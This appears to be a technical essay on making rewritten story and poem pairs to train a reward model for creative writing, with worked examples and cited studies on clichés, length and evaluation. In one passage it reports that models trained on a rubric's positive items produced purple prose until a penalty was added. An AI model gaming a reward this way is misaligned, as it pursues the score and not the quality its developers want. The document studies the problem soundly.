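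The usual measure is the rare-word rate, the share of words that fall below a chosen frequency in general English. A program would look up each word in a frequency list. By eye, ten words here look rare (deposited, overcoat, enquired, vessel, contemplated, murmured, gateau, conveyed, consumed and gloom), or about 20 per 100 words. The source text has none.

A single rare word can change a story's content as well as its vocabulary. "Murmured" makes the father quieter, and "contemplated" implies that he is thinking. The larger change is to the narrator. A child wouldn't say "conveyed it upstairs", so the narrator becomes an adult looking back or a child trying to sound sophisticated. A family that eats gateau also sounds better off than one that eats cake. Readers who prefer the source text may miss the child's voice rather than dislike rare words.

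*Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) treats complex vocabulary as a fault when it doesn't suit its context, such as when a general gardening article discusses phenolic compounds. In fiction the context includes the speaker, so a retired judge could say "conveyed" without harming the story. The developer can add "Use only words that this narrator would use" to the prompt, but that leaves very little to replace in a story with a child narrator. Such a story is better kept for another feature, and vocabulary pairs are better made from stories with an educated narrator or an unobtrusive third-person one.

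### Length

The instruction could be: "Make the passage twice as long in plain words. Add no event, object, image or line of dialogue."

> Dad came home after ten, which was late. He put his boots by the stove, **where he always put them**, and he sat down with his coat still on. He did not take it off. Mum asked him about the boat. **She wanted to know what had happened with it. He looked at his hands for a while before he said anything.** "Sold," he said. **That was all he said.** I had saved him half my cake. I had kept it for him. I took it upstairs with me and I ate it there, on my own, in the dark.

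The word-count ratio, the length of the rewrite divided by that of the source text, is 100/50 = 2.0, as instructed. The vocabulary is still plain, but the pace is slower, with 21 words between the mother's question and the answer instead of five. The father's one-word reply also loses force because the next sentence points out how short it was. "Where he always put them" adds a habit that isn't in the source text.

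A better instruction could forbid the new habit, but a rewriter that may add nothing new can lengthen a text only by repeating or explaining, and good readers count both as faults. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), eight writers with graduate training edited 200 machine-written paragraphs, and all eight marked redundant exposition as a problem. For *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write long stories and built a scoring rubric with one penalty for over-explanation and redundancy and another for drift and bloat. A padded rewrite is therefore usually worse than its source text, so a tie label would usually be false.

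The alternative is to lengthen a story with concrete detail, which changes its content and may well improve it. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, edits for lack of specificity typically made the text longer. A rewrite therefore almost never changes length alone, though small cuts come close. The developer asks the model to remove a tenth of a long story by cutting only redundant phrases, then has an editor confirm that the cuts made no difference.

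Padded rewrites are rightly labeled "worse", so the training data also need good long texts labeled "better", which published fiction can supply. When GPT-5.4 scored stories on the POLARIS rubric, human-written stories averaged 68.1 at 1,000 to 4,000 words and 71.4 at 8,000 to 12,000 words. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, was asked for stories of the same lengths, and its average fell from 35.1 to −11.8. A reward model that learned only from padded rewrites could not tell these two kinds of long story apart. A word-count ratio can't distinguish them either, but counting repeated phrases helps. Rajendhran and colleagues measure the share of four-word sequences that recur in a story, and part of their repetition penalty begins once that share exceeds 8%.

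### Clichés

The instruction could be: "Replace up to three descriptions with phrases from the attached list. Keep the length within 10%."

> Dad came home after ten. He put his boots by the stove and sat down **with a heavy heart**. Mum asked about the boat. **Time stood still.** "Sold," he said, **his voice barely above a whisper**. I had saved him half my cake. I took it upstairs and ate it in the dark.

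Three stock phrases in 53 words is a rate of 57 per 1,000 words. That is far too high for a whole story, but in a passage this short even one phrase gives a rate of about 19. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) measures the share of all words that belong to clichés, which also reflects the length of the phrases. Here that share is 12 words out of 53, or 23%.

The clichés have replaced the two most important details. The coat showed that the father had not really settled, and the hands were the ones that had worked the boat. "With a heavy heart" also states a feeling that the child could only guess at. This pair would teach the reward model to prefer concrete images, which is reasonable but different from teaching it to avoid clichés. A cleaner rewrite replaces a plain phrase with a cliché that conveys the same fact, such as changing "it was raining hard" to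 "it was raining cats and dogs". Character names are even easier to rewrite, because a program can replace every "Nadia" with "Elara", a name that language models use constantly, and leave the rest of the story unchanged.

The attached list matters a great deal. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, describe a way to build one from a model's own habits. They generated 2,000 stories per model from Reddit writing prompts, counted words and short phrases, and divided each frequency by its frequency in human writing:

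ratio = frequency in the model's stories / frequency in human text

The human frequencies came from a general word-frequency list for single words, and from Reddit fiction and Project Gutenberg books for phrases. For Gemma-3-12b, the ratio was 85,513 for "Elara", 1,192 for "heart hammered ribs" and 731 for "voice trembling slightly". Ratios this large partly reflect how rare the item is in human text, so a developer should also look at how often it appears in the model's stories. The phrase counts leave out small words such as "against" and "his", so a program that searches for these phrases has to leave them out too. The lists were similar within a family of models but differed between families, so a list made from one company's model may miss words and phrases that another's overuses.

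A high ratio identifies phrases that reveal machine writing, which are not quite the same as clichés. "Time stood still" is a cliché, but if human writers use it as often as the model does, its ratio is 1 and it stays off the list. To find clichés, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* gives a language model a definition (phrases that have lost their impact through overuse) and an example with the clichés marked, then asks it to list those in a new text. A developer needs the ratios to make the writer model sound less like a machine and the definition to make its prose fresher.

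A person should check either list. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, argue that raw frequency is not enough and should be compared with frequency in writing of the same genre and purpose. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), human reviewers confirmed 94% of 80 candidate stock openings in English and Spanish. The rest were genre conventions such as "once upon a time", which a fairy tale should be free to use. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* also treats clichés as a flaw, but its definition allows that an occasional one can be effective.

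Lists of machine phrases also go out of date. *SlopBench* (2026) compares how often models and people use markers such as "delve", "tapestry" and the "not X but Y" construction in emails, essays, chat and social posts. The typical model used six classes of marker, including three of the best known, no more often than people did in any domain where the benchmark scored them. None of this text was fiction, but a developer who copies a list of famous phrases from 2024 could put a lot of effort into correcting habits that current models no longer have.

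Some tools merge several writing habits into one score. EQ-Bench, a benchmark for emotional intelligence and creative writing, has a Slop-Score that gives 60% of its weight to overused words, 25% to "not X, but Y" constructions and 15% to three-word phrases, according to *Output-Space Search* (2026). To check a rewrite, the developer needs the components separately, because the total could hide that the rewrite replaced stock phrases with "not X, but Y" constructions. The combined score may still be convenient for ranking models.

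Removing surface phrases also leaves much of a machine-written story intact. In *StoryScope* (2026), a classifier separated human from AI stories with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 93.2% using only narrative features, such as how openly a story states its theme and whether its events run in order. Adding style features raised the score only slightly. A reward model trained on cliché pairs can learn about clichés, but not about the tidy plots of so many machine-written stories.

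### Style

A style is a collection of habits, so the developer has to decide which ones an instruction like "rewrite this in a lyrical style" should cover. For a figurative style, a usable instruction is "Give three of the seven sentences a metaphor or simile. Use ordinary words."

> Dad came home after ten. He put his boots, two tired dogs, by the stove and sat down with his coat still on. Mum asked about the boat. **His hands missed the ropes.** "Sold," he said. I had saved him half my cake. I took it upstairs and **fed it to the dark**.

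"His hands missed the ropes" shifts the point of view from the child to the father for one sentence, because a child at the table can see the father look at his hands but can't know what they miss. The rewrite also leaves out the father looking at his hands. "Fed it to the dark" makes it unclear whether the child ate the cake or threw it away, although the model was instructed to keep every event.

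A rewrite can also move the point of view to a later time. If it began "I still think of the night Dad came home", the narrator would become an adult and the scene would become a memory, much like the retrospective framing that van Nuenen found. After each rewrite, the developer can ask the model to list every sentence that reports a thought or feeling, and to say who could have known it. The list is only a starting point for the human reader, since the model may not notice its own mistakes.

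A developer can measure a style with a classifier or a checklist. A classifier trained on texts with and without the style estimates the probability that a new text has it. But a classifier for lyrical style may learn the usual subjects of lyrical writers instead of their manner, and then score any story about the sea as lyrical. A checklist is cruder but easier to inspect. It might record the share of sentences with a figure of speech, the average sentence length and the number of sentence fragments.

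Checklist items should not depend on fine distinctions. *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025) planned to use Claude and GPT-4o to count figures of speech, but switched to two people because both models kept confusing similes with metaphors. Even the two people agreed on only 80% of labels for human texts and 84% for machine texts. Newer models may do better, but it is still safer to count all comparisons together and have a person check a sample.

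Here are all five versions on every measure:

| Version | Words | Word-count ratio | Rare words per 100 | Stock phrases per 1,000 | Sentences with a figure of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source text | 50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 7 |
| Vocabulary | 49 | 0.98 | 20 | 0 | 0 of 7 |
| Length | 100 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 11 |
| Clichés | 53 | 1.06 | 0 | 57 | 2 of 7 |
| Style | 53 | 1.06 | 0 | 0 | 3 of 7 |

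The cliché rewrite also scores on the last measure, because a heavy heart and time standing still are both old metaphors. The developer would miss this if they checked each rewrite only for its own target feature. But the table doesn't show the child who became an adult, the slower answer, the missing coat or the father's inner life, which can be found only by reading the two versions together.

### Telling earned ornament from overloaded prose

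When choosing source texts, the developer needs to know whether a text's ornate prose is good, and counting rare words or metaphors cannot show that. The POLARIS rubric, which has six positive items and ten negative ones, helps separate good ornate prose from bad. A language model scores each item and quotes short passages from the story as evidence.

The positive item for voice adds up to 15 points for diction, rhythm and syntax that seem deliberate and suit the story. The negative item for overwrought language deducts up to 20 points for strained comparisons, sentences that sound literary but mean nothing, and density. A story can lose points for density even if every comparison is good, because readers tire when sentence after sentence contains one. High-register prose that "earns its texture and varies in density" counts towards voice and should lose no points.

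An editor can apply the same distinction by asking what a comparison tells the reader and how much plain prose surrounds it. In the style rewrite above, comparing the boots to two tired dogs suggests the father's exhaustion without naming it, so it probably passes. "Fed it to the dark" fails because it obscures an event and conveys only a mood.

Rajendhran and colleagues used the rubric as a training reward. For each prompt, Qwen3.5-9B wrote five stories, and the researchers added a sixth by a human author as a high-scoring example. Gemini 3 Flash scored all six on the rubric. The researchers added the item for overwrought language after seeing that models trained to score well on the positive items wrote purple prose.

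Training raised the model's average score from 18.5 to 52.1 with GPT-5.4 as the judge. In a small study with two human annotators, the trained model won 67.5% of comparisons with the original, counting ties as half a win. Its prose remained overloaded, though. On EQ-Bench Longform, a related test that scores faults from 0 to 20, purple prose fell only from 15.5 to 14.5 and forced poetry or metaphor from 17.4 to 16.3, while weak dialogue fell from 11.8 to 5.5. The human annotators also complained of heavy, jargon-filled language.

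Rajendhran and colleagues suggest the habit may come from the original model's style. The reward may have contributed, since the rubric also gives points for a distinctive voice and rich sensory detail, and ornate prose is an easy way to attempt both. Rajendhran and colleagues report no comparison of models trained with and without the overwrought-language item, so it is unclear how much the item helped.

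Their work also shows clear over-correction in the standard formula for EQ-Bench Longform, which gives forced poetry five times the weight of any other item. The team had fine-tuned one copy of the model directly on human stories, and it wrote so badly that it averaged −60.6 on their rubric. Under the standard formula, this copy still outscored the original model, 41.9 to 32.2, because its prose had no metaphors to mark down as forced. When the researchers weighted all items equally, the fine-tuned copy dropped to 26.0 and the original rose to 42.6.

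The rubric is a reasonable first way to sort source texts. GPT-5.4's scores barely changed when it scored the same stories three times, but that test used an earlier rubric with nine negative items, which apparently didn't yet include the one for overwrought language. People also disagree about ornate prose. One annotator gave a story about a heroic quest to wash dishes 5 out of 5, while the other gave it 2 and objected that the metaphors often didn't match the action. A developer should therefore label an ornate story "earned" only if several readers agree.

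### From ornate to plain

Rewriting in the opposite direction starts from an ornate text. This one has 52 words:

> My grandmother's piano stood in the parlour, black, polished and too grand for the room. No one in that house had played a note since the telegram. On Sundays she dusted the keys from left to right, sounding the scale as she went, and she wept.

The instruction could be: "Replace each figure of speech and ornate phrase with the plainest wording that gives the same information."

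> My grandmother's piano stood in the parlour. It was black and polished and **too grand for a farm**, and no one in that house had played it since the telegram. On Sundays she dusted the keys from left to right. They sounded a scale as she went, and she wept.

The rewrite has 50 words, a length ratio of 0.96, and no figures of speech, while each of the two sentences in the source text had one. Without the second half of the instruction, a model could delete the bishop, which would leave 44 words and no hint that the family farmed. The rewrite still changed more than the figures of speech. It has four sentences instead of two, so the average sentence is half as long. The joke about the bishop has become a flat remark, and the piano no longer seems to be doing the grandmother a kindness.

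Many readers would probably prefer the ornate source text. If they do, it should be labeled as chosen, which makes this a crossed pair. If the same instruction were applied to an overloaded story, readers might prefer the plain version. The label therefore depends on whether the ornament improved the text, not on the direction of the rewrite.

Working in both directions also means that the rewriting model produces both plain and ornate texts, so the ornate texts are no longer the only ones it has rewritten. But a model that avoids one habit may fall back on a similar one. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that banning the name Elara made Hemlock more common, and predicts, without having tested it, that banning "shimmer" would lead to more "glimmer". General instructions against clichés mostly left stock patterns in place, and in one setting an anti-slop prompt raised their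 concentration from 32.5% to 53.8%. Specifying the exact phrases to remove from the source text, then running the phrase counter on their replacements, is more reliable.

### Why several changes at once weaken a pair

The linear example from the previous section shows what a leak does to the reward model. Let the score now include length, l:

r = a·q + b·v + c·l

Suppose that b = 0.5 and c = 0, so the reward model favours ornateness and ignores length. A rewrite adds two units of ornateness and, through a leak, one unit of length. Readers find the two versions equally good, so the developer labels the pair a tie. The tie requires

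2b + c = 0

Many choices of weights would satisfy this, including setting both to zero. Training adjusts each weight in proportion to how much its feature differs within the pair, so b falls twice as fast as c. If nothing else constrains the weights, they settle at b = 0.1 and c = −0.2, where the two scores are equal and the pair stops changing the weights. The reward model still gives slightly higher scores to ornate writing, and it now also penalises length. With a "worse" label, both weights would keep falling.

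More pairs with the same leak only repeat the same equation. A rewrite that added two units of ornateness and removed one unit of length would give 2b − c = 0, and the two equations together force both weights to zero. So a rewrite with a leak can still be useful if the leak goes the other way in other pairs.

Leaks from different language models tend to go the same way. In van Nuenen's experiment, each of the 13 measures moved in the same direction with all three models, which came from three companies, so using several rewriting models would not have cancelled the changes out. Wu and colleagues cite a study by Sourati and colleagues in which rewriting by language models cut the variation in writing complexity by 21% to 50%, depending on the dataset and the model. The developer has to create the variation deliberately, for instance by asking for half of the ornate rewrites to be a little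 shorter than their source texts and half a little longer.

The same method can separate the elements of a style. If a checklist defines lyrical style as figures of speech and long sentences, a pair that changes both can only teach the reward model how to score the combination. To learn how to score each element, the model needs some rewrites with figures of speech in short sentences, and others with long sentences and no figures of speech.

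## Rewriting poems

A synonym in a poem has to fit the metre and rhyme as well as the meaning. Replacing "steed" with "horse" in the line "In truth he was a noble steed", from Byron's *Mazeppa*, keeps the meaning and the metre, since each word is a single stressed syllable, but breaks the rhyme with "breed" at the end of the next line. Most synonyms also differ in length, which can break the metre. "The kitchen clock had stopped at four" has eight syllables, alternately unstressed and stressed, while "The kitchen chronometer had desisted at four" has thirteen and no regular beat.

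Other changes cause the same problem. Adding words to a line changes its metre, and adding a stanza moves the poem's ending. Free verse has no fixed metre or rhyme, but a longer phrase still shifts the line breaks.

Sound and word order can also carry part of the meaning. Take this quatrain (a stanza of four lines), which has 25 words:

> The kitchen clock had stopped at four.  
> I wound it with its key.  
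> It ticked the way it ticked before  
> you went away to sea.

The third line sounds complete on its own because "before" can mean "earlier". The fourth line then makes "before" the start of a clause about someone who left. The repeated "ticked" and the short words in a steady beat imitate the clock. A summary such as "the clock works as it did before you left" keeps the facts but loses these effects.

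### Brooks's objection

The American critic Cleanth Brooks, in *The Heresy of Paraphrase*, a chapter of *The Well Wrought Urn* (1947), argued that such losses are not accidents of bad paraphrasing. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A poem is an arrangement of attitudes, connotations and images that pull against one another until the poem balances them. Brooks compares this structure to a ballet or a play and calls it "a pattern of resolved stresses".
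2. Any statement in the poem gets its exact force from that arrangement, because the imagery and rhythm qualify it. Keats's "Beauty is truth" means something more particular at the end of his ode than it would on a poster.
3. A paraphrase lifts the statement out and leaves the qualifications behind.
4. A critic who tries to put the qualifications back tends to need new metaphors, which need paraphrasing in turn.
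5. A paraphrase can therefore point towards what a poem means, but it cannot capture the poem's essence or replace it.

Brooks was writing about prose paraphrase, but the argument extends to a poem rewritten as another poem. New words create a new arrangement, and if the arrangement determines what each statement means, the content changes too. No rewrite could then keep a poem's content fixed, so a counterfactual rewrite in the strict sense would be impossible.

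### Replies, and what they leave open

Kivy (2011) denies the conclusion in *Paraphrasing Poetry (for Profit and Pleasure)*, arguing that if a poem has a meaning, other words can express it.

Currie and Frascaroli (2021), in *Poetry and the Possibility of Paraphrase*, distinguish the weak claim that no single paraphrase expresses everything a poem means from the strong claim that some part of the meaning cannot appear in any paraphrase. They accept the weak claim and doubt the strong one. Their example is T. S. Eliot's line about three white leopards sitting under a juniper tree. Readers take it for granted that there are exactly three leopards and that they are above ground. A critic can state either fact, but a paraphrase that included them would make readers wonder about a fourth leopard, or about leopards in tunnels. So each paraphrase leaves something out or adds something unwanted,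 even though every part of the meaning can be stated in some paraphrase.

Rhythm and imagery are harder for this reply to account for, because no statement reproduces them. Currie and Frascaroli treat them as helping a reader work out the meaning without being part of it. They admit that this can look like relabelling, and that they have no decisive argument for separating rhythm and imagery from meaning in this way.

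Snaevarr (2004), in *The Heresy of Paraphrase Revisited*, takes Brooks's side. He turned the opening of Ezra Pound's "Canto I", a sea voyage adapted from Homer, into plain prose, and found the result "an empty shell" that had lost the rhythm suggesting the ship's movement. But he also made changes that putting the poem into prose didn't require. He turned Pound's single ship into several and described the sheep as black, when in the lines he quotes it is the ship that is black. Even a careful rewriter can easily introduce leaks like these, so the example is weaker evidence that poems in general resist rewriting.

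Snaevarr also makes an exception for William Carlos Williams's "This Is Just to Say", a short apology for eating someone's plums. He thinks a prose version is an adequate replacement, and would be better still if it kept the poem's rhythm. He considers such poems untypical because their effect depends on a tradition of more obviously poetic ones. A developer only needs the point that some poems lose more than others when reworded.

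Even if Brooks's critics are right about meaning, their replies don't give a developer a tie pair, because a rewrite can pass every test of meaning and still be a worse poem. Snaevarr's version of the Williams poem changes "so sweet / and so cold" to "very sweet and cold". The information is the same, but few readers would enjoy it as much. Currie and Frascaroli point out that we admire an archer's shot as well as the fact that the arrow hit the target, and that nobody would admire someone who walked up and pushed the arrow in. A poem is likewise an achievement in choosing words. A paraphrase doesn't preserve that achievement, which is what a reward model is meant to score.

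The objection also proves less than it seems to. A tie label requires only that two texts be equally good, and two poems with nothing in common can be. Brooks's argument does cast doubt on explanations of why readers prefer one version to another. Readers who prefer the clock quatrain to a version in rarer words may do so only because the rewrite lost the ticking. This is the problem of leaks again, except that in verse some leak is almost certain.

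### What a rewriter can keep

A developer can drop the demand for identical content and ask for the same speaker, situation, images and form. An instruction for a rhymed poem could be:

> Keep the speaker, the person addressed and the situation. Keep every image, in the same order. Keep the number of lines, the syllables and stresses in each line, and the rhyme scheme. Do not rhyme a word with itself. Leave a line alone if you cannot change it within these rules.

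Asking a rewrite to keep a poem's images is reasonable. In *Mental Imagery and Poetry*, Liu (2023) argues against the usual view that prose cannot capture what a poem makes readers imagine, though she allows that features of poetry shape some aspects of that imagery. If prose can capture that imagery, keeping it should be easier in a rewrite that stays in verse.

The instruction fixes metre and rhyme but leaves other features of sound free to change. As with other leaks, these changes should differ from pair to pair, or the reward model may learn a rule about consonants. Keeping the metre also prevents added length, one of the most common leaks in prose rewrites, because a rewriter that has to keep a line to eight syllables cannot make it longer.

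A program can count lines and syllables, look up stresses in a pronouncing dictionary and test for rhyme. Chen, Gröner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Diversity in Automatic Poetry Generation*, used a rhyme classifier that distinguishes true rhymes from repetitions of the same word. They trained 36 models on English or German quatrains and compared 1,000 poems from each with human ones. The models often rhymed less than human poets, and many didn't match the human range of poem lengths. These results are a reason to check rewrites, but the newest model tested was LLaMA3-8B, a small model from 2024, so they don't reliably show how often a current model would fail.

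### Three rewrites of the quatrain

Bold type again marks changes outside the target feature. For vocabulary, the instruction is to use rarer words within the rules above:

> The kitchen timepiece **ceased** at four.  
> I wound it with its key.  
> It **pulsed** the way it **pulsed** before  
> you **sallied forth** to sea.

The rewrite keeps the metre and all four rhyme words. It also keeps "wound", because it is hard to find a rarer one-syllable verb with the same meaning. "Timepiece" is one syllable longer than "clock", so the line drops "had", which changes the story slightly. In the source text, the clock has already stopped when the speaker comes to it. In the rewrite, it stops as part of the action, as if the speaker were in the room at four. "Pulsed" suggests a heartbeat instead of a tick, and "sallied forth" makes the departure jaunty. As with stories, rarer words suit a speaker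 who already talks this way.

For length, the instruction is to add a stanza in the same form and in plain words, with no new event, image or thought. The first stanza stays as it was, and this follows it:

> It ticked as it had **always** done.  
> It ticked **all through the day**.  
> **It did not stop for anyone,**  
> **and you were still away.**

The poem now has 49 words, 1.96 times as many as the original, and exactly twice as many syllables. A rewriter can pad prose by repetition, but a longer rhymed stanza needs new line endings, which add new content. "Day" adds a stretch of time. "Anyone" adds a general remark about time that is close to a proverb. "Away" settles whether the person has come back, which the source text leaves open. "Always" contradicts the first line, where the clock had stopped. The turn on "before" no longer ends the poem.

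The longer poem should be labeled "worse," like padded prose. Making a small cut, such as removing one return of the refrain from a long ballad, is again cleaner.

For clichés, the instruction is to replace one line with a stock image:

> The kitchen clock had stopped at four.  
> I wound it with its key.  
> It beat just like a heart **before**  
> you went away to sea.

The rewrite still has 25 words and keeps the form, but it replaces the source's comparison of the clock's ticking now and then with a stock image. "Before you went away" now seems to describe when the clock was beating, although the speaker has only just wound it. "Before" is in bold because its role in the sentence changed though the word did not, so a program that lists altered words would not flag it.

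As in prose, the stock phrase should convey the same fact as the words it replaces. In the middle of a line, "black as slate" can become "black as night" without changing the number of syllables or the stress pattern.

### Who can judge a poem

Someone has to decide whether "pulsed" made the quatrain worse, and readers differ sharply in what they like in poetry. *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues, 2025) used place of publication as the measure of quality. It reused 90 poems that Lamb and colleagues had collected for a 2015 study. Thirty came from *Poetry*, a leading magazine, thirty from smaller magazines that paid $5 to $10 a poem, and thirty from the beginners' section of a website, where they had received no positive feedback.

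In Lamb and colleagues' study, non-expert crowd-sourced judges tended to reverse this order, rating the beginners' poems highest and those from *Poetry* lowest. Sawicki and colleagues then gave the poems to two language models from 2024, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, adapting the Consensual Assessment Technique, in which experts rate creative work independently, without set criteria and without knowing who made it. In the main experiment, the model scored and ranked 15 poems in each prompt, five from each group. The researchers repeated this with 100 different selections and averaged the results.

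The table gives Spearman's rank correlation with the ranking by place of publication. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order.

| Judge | Task | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Non-expert people | Quality | −0.33 |
| Non-expert people | Novelty (their best result) | 0.38 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Sorting single poems into the three groups | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | Sorting single poems into the three groups | 0.62 |
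| Claude 3 Opus | Quality, all 90 poems at once | 0.57 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Quality, 15 poems at a time | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | Quality, 15 poems at a time | 0.82 |

Sawicki and colleagues credit the improvement to forced comparison, since a model that has to rank poems cannot give them all middling marks. The poets' names may also have helped. The ranking prompts asked for each poem's author and title in the answer, so the prompts apparently included those names, which the Consensual Assessment Technique forbids. A model that recognised a well-known poet could have guessed the magazine without judging the poem.

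The scores on different criteria are also suspiciously alike. The researchers defined "similarity" (to other poems) as the opposite of "innovativeness", yet the poems from *Poetry* scored highest on both. When Claude 3 Opus ranked 15 poems, with 15 points for first place and 1 for last, the poems from *Poetry* averaged 10.83 for innovativeness and 11.22 for similarity. The website's poems averaged 4.26 and 4.13. Unless the researchers reversed one scale without mentioning it, the model's scores on different criteria reflected one general impression of each poem. If a developer asks such a model whether only the vocabulary of a poem has changed, the answer may reflect that same general impression.

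Each model was very consistent when it ranked one set of 15 poems ten times, with reliability between 0.9 and 0.99 for the averaged scores. This reliability measures a model's agreement with itself, so ten runs can't replace ten independent readers.

The study didn't include a new panel of human experts. It compared whole poems by different people, and telling a poem in *Poetry* from a beginner's is much easier than judging whether "ticked" or "pulsed" works better in the same line. Sawicki and colleagues also didn't train a reward model, so the correlations give no direct evidence about how well one would learn from rewritten poems.

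The crowd's result matters more for labelling. If non-experts rank published poems in the opposite order from the editors who chose them, one group may judge a rewrite equal to the original while the other finds it plainly worse. Before collecting labels, the developer has to decide whose taste the writer model should serve, and then recruit readers from that group. They should see the two versions without names, in random order, and read both aloud, since a silent reader can easily miss a change in the poem's sound.

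## Checking that content and quality stayed the same

A careful instruction makes a sound rewrite more likely, but each rewrite still needs checking, and a language model's approval is not enough. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, had a model edit short stories so that a later passage contradicted an earlier fact. An automatic filter kept an edit only if the model confirmed the contradiction in at least four of five attempts. People then read about 300 of the remaining stories and accepted only 207. The models date from 2024 and newer ones may do better, but a developer should still expect to discard some approved rewrites.

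A pair should pass four tests before it enters the training data. Programs and language models can run the first three on every pair. The fourth needs human readers, so developers usually run it on a sample.

### Did the target feature move?

The developer measures the target feature in both versions and rejects the pair if the change is smaller than a minimum fixed in advance. If the instruction asked for twelve rarer words, the minimum might be eight. An upper limit is also useful, because models overshoot. If the feature hardly changed but one version is still labeled "worse", the pair trains the reward model on whatever else differs between them.

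Counting words doesn't measure how a story uses them. Suppose a pompous uncle speaks three clichés and the other characters laugh at him. The rewrite adds three more clichés to the narration, all meant seriously. The count has doubled, but the joke is lost because the narrator now sounds like the uncle.

### Did the events survive?

Before looking at the rewrite, the developer writes an event checklist of everything that happens in the source text. The checklist for the boat passage has nine items. The father comes home after ten, puts his boots by the stove, sits down in his coat, looks at his hands and says "Sold". The mother asks about the boat. The child has saved half a cake, takes it upstairs and eats it in the dark. The cliché rewrite fails on the coat and the hands, and the style rewrite fails on the hands and the cake.

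A checklist catches only losses, but an entailment test can also catch additions. A text entails a statement if anyone who accepts the text has to accept the statement. The source text and the rewrite should each entail everything in the other. The padded version of the boat passage keeps all nine events, so it entails everything in the source text. But it fails the test because it adds that the father always puts his boots by the stove, which the source text doesn't entail.

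Some published checks are too lax for this purpose. *StoryLens* (Cui, Mei and colleagues, 2026) rewrote chapters of novels to suit particular readers. To check a rewrite, a language model marks each of its claims as entailed, neutral or contradicted. Neutral claims count as faithful, which makes sense when the aim is to enrich a story. In a counterfactual rewrite, a neutral claim is a leak because it adds content that the original lacks. The paper's pilot study suggests how much such additions can affect reader satisfaction. Ten participants gave the original passages an average satisfaction score of 3.43, passages in a new style 3.51, and passages with added context and detail 4.27. If a rewrite gained that much from additions, it would be wrong to label it as tied with the original.

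An average can also stay high when a rewrite loses something important. A second score by Cui and colleagues gives a weight of 0.9 to the share of entries preserved in a graph of the story's entities, and 0.1 to the share of preserved subject-verb-object triplets, such as "he, put, boots". If each of the nine events in the boat passage counted as one triplet, a rewrite that kept every entity but lost one event would score about 0.99, even if that event was the sale of the boat. Requiring every event on the checklist is safer than setting a threshold for an average.

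Checking only for contradictions is weaker still. In *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (Park, Yang and Vaniushkina, 2026), language models retold news articles as stories, and 562 of the stories did not contradict the article. In 34% of those, at least one model judge detected a distortion of who was responsible for what, as when "the army burned the village" becomes "the village burned". Two judges agreed in only 27 of the 562, so the true rate is uncertain. The first direction of the entailment test would catch this example, because "the village burned" does not imply that the army burned it.

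If the target feature is point of view, the developer also has to decide which losses of content are acceptable because the narrator has changed. Park and colleagues assigned each story a narrator, and three of the researchers independently relabelled 18 cases in which the judges had disagreed about whether a loss was acceptable for this reason. The three researchers' agreement was slightly below chance.

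Entailment checks, in either direction, do not reliably cover what a story implies. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) collected machine-written summaries of short stories from Reddit. In one story, the narrator visits the grave of a mother remembered as sweet, and her voice answers from it with abuse. Three models, all old by now, summarised the visit as fond or comforting. A rewriter that misread the story in the same way could keep every event and remove the irony.

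People miss such errors too. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged 97% of the summaries faithful, workers on Upwork 64%, and the researchers 45%. Three Upwork workers who labelled the summaries sentence by sentence agreed almost perfectly with each other, but they still missed errors that other methods found.

It helped to have GPT-4 list possible errors for readers to accept or reject. Among 21 faulty summaries whose error one of the three workers had overlooked, readers with such a list caught 16, and the researchers without one caught 11. However, readers also accepted some listed errors that were not real. A similar list for a rewrite could include questions about what the text implies, such as whether the reader still suspects the narrator by the end of the first page.

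*Content vs. Form* (2026), which studies essay scores, used a language model to check whether each rewritten essay kept the original's meaning, ignoring differences in style. If a rewrite failed, a second prompt requested another attempt. This automated loop is reasonable for essays, and few rewrites needed the second attempt. With fiction, a developer who repeats the loop until every rewrite passes will gradually collect rewrites with faults the checker can't detect. A checker instructed to ignore style is also unlikely to flag a child character whose dialogue has become too formal for a child.

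### Did anything else move?

The developer next runs the counters for all the other features, because these can change even when the facts are preserved. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) checked 10 of its rewritten articles and found the key facts sufficiently intact in nine. But the average length had fallen by 40%, from 230.8 words to 138.8. A reward model trained on such pairs could learn from the difference in length, whatever feature the pairs were meant to teach.

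Each pair needs a tolerance, such as 10% for length, and the batch needs one as well. If every rewrite is 8% shorter than its source text, every pair passes, but the reward model sees the same small difference thousands of times. The average change across the batch should therefore be close to zero. (Regularities that nobody thought to count need tests of their own, which a later section covers.)

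Automatic counts don't measure voice, but an easy substitute is to show each version to different readers and ask them who is speaking, how old the speaker is and what mood the speaker is in. For the vocabulary rewrite of the boat passage, the answer would probably change from a child to an adult. Answers about mood can also help reveal lost irony, but not if readers take the source text literally.

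### Do blind readers agree with the label?

The developer tests a label by showing readers both versions in random order, without revealing which is the rewrite, and asking which is better. Readers should see the whole story, because a rewritten opening that gives away the narrator's lie may weaken the ending.

Quality judges should not know which version a machine wrote, because that knowledge can change their choice. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took 30 of the 99 versions of one trivial anecdote in Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, paired each with a version by GPT-4, and asked which better matched the intended style. People chose GPT-4's version 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% when they were swapped. For 13 language models, the figures were 29.8% and 64.1%. The question was about style, not overall quality, but readers who know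 which text a machine rewrote may well rate it lower, even if it is as good as the source. A language model that has just compared the events in the two texts knows which is the source, so it should not judge quality in the same conversation.

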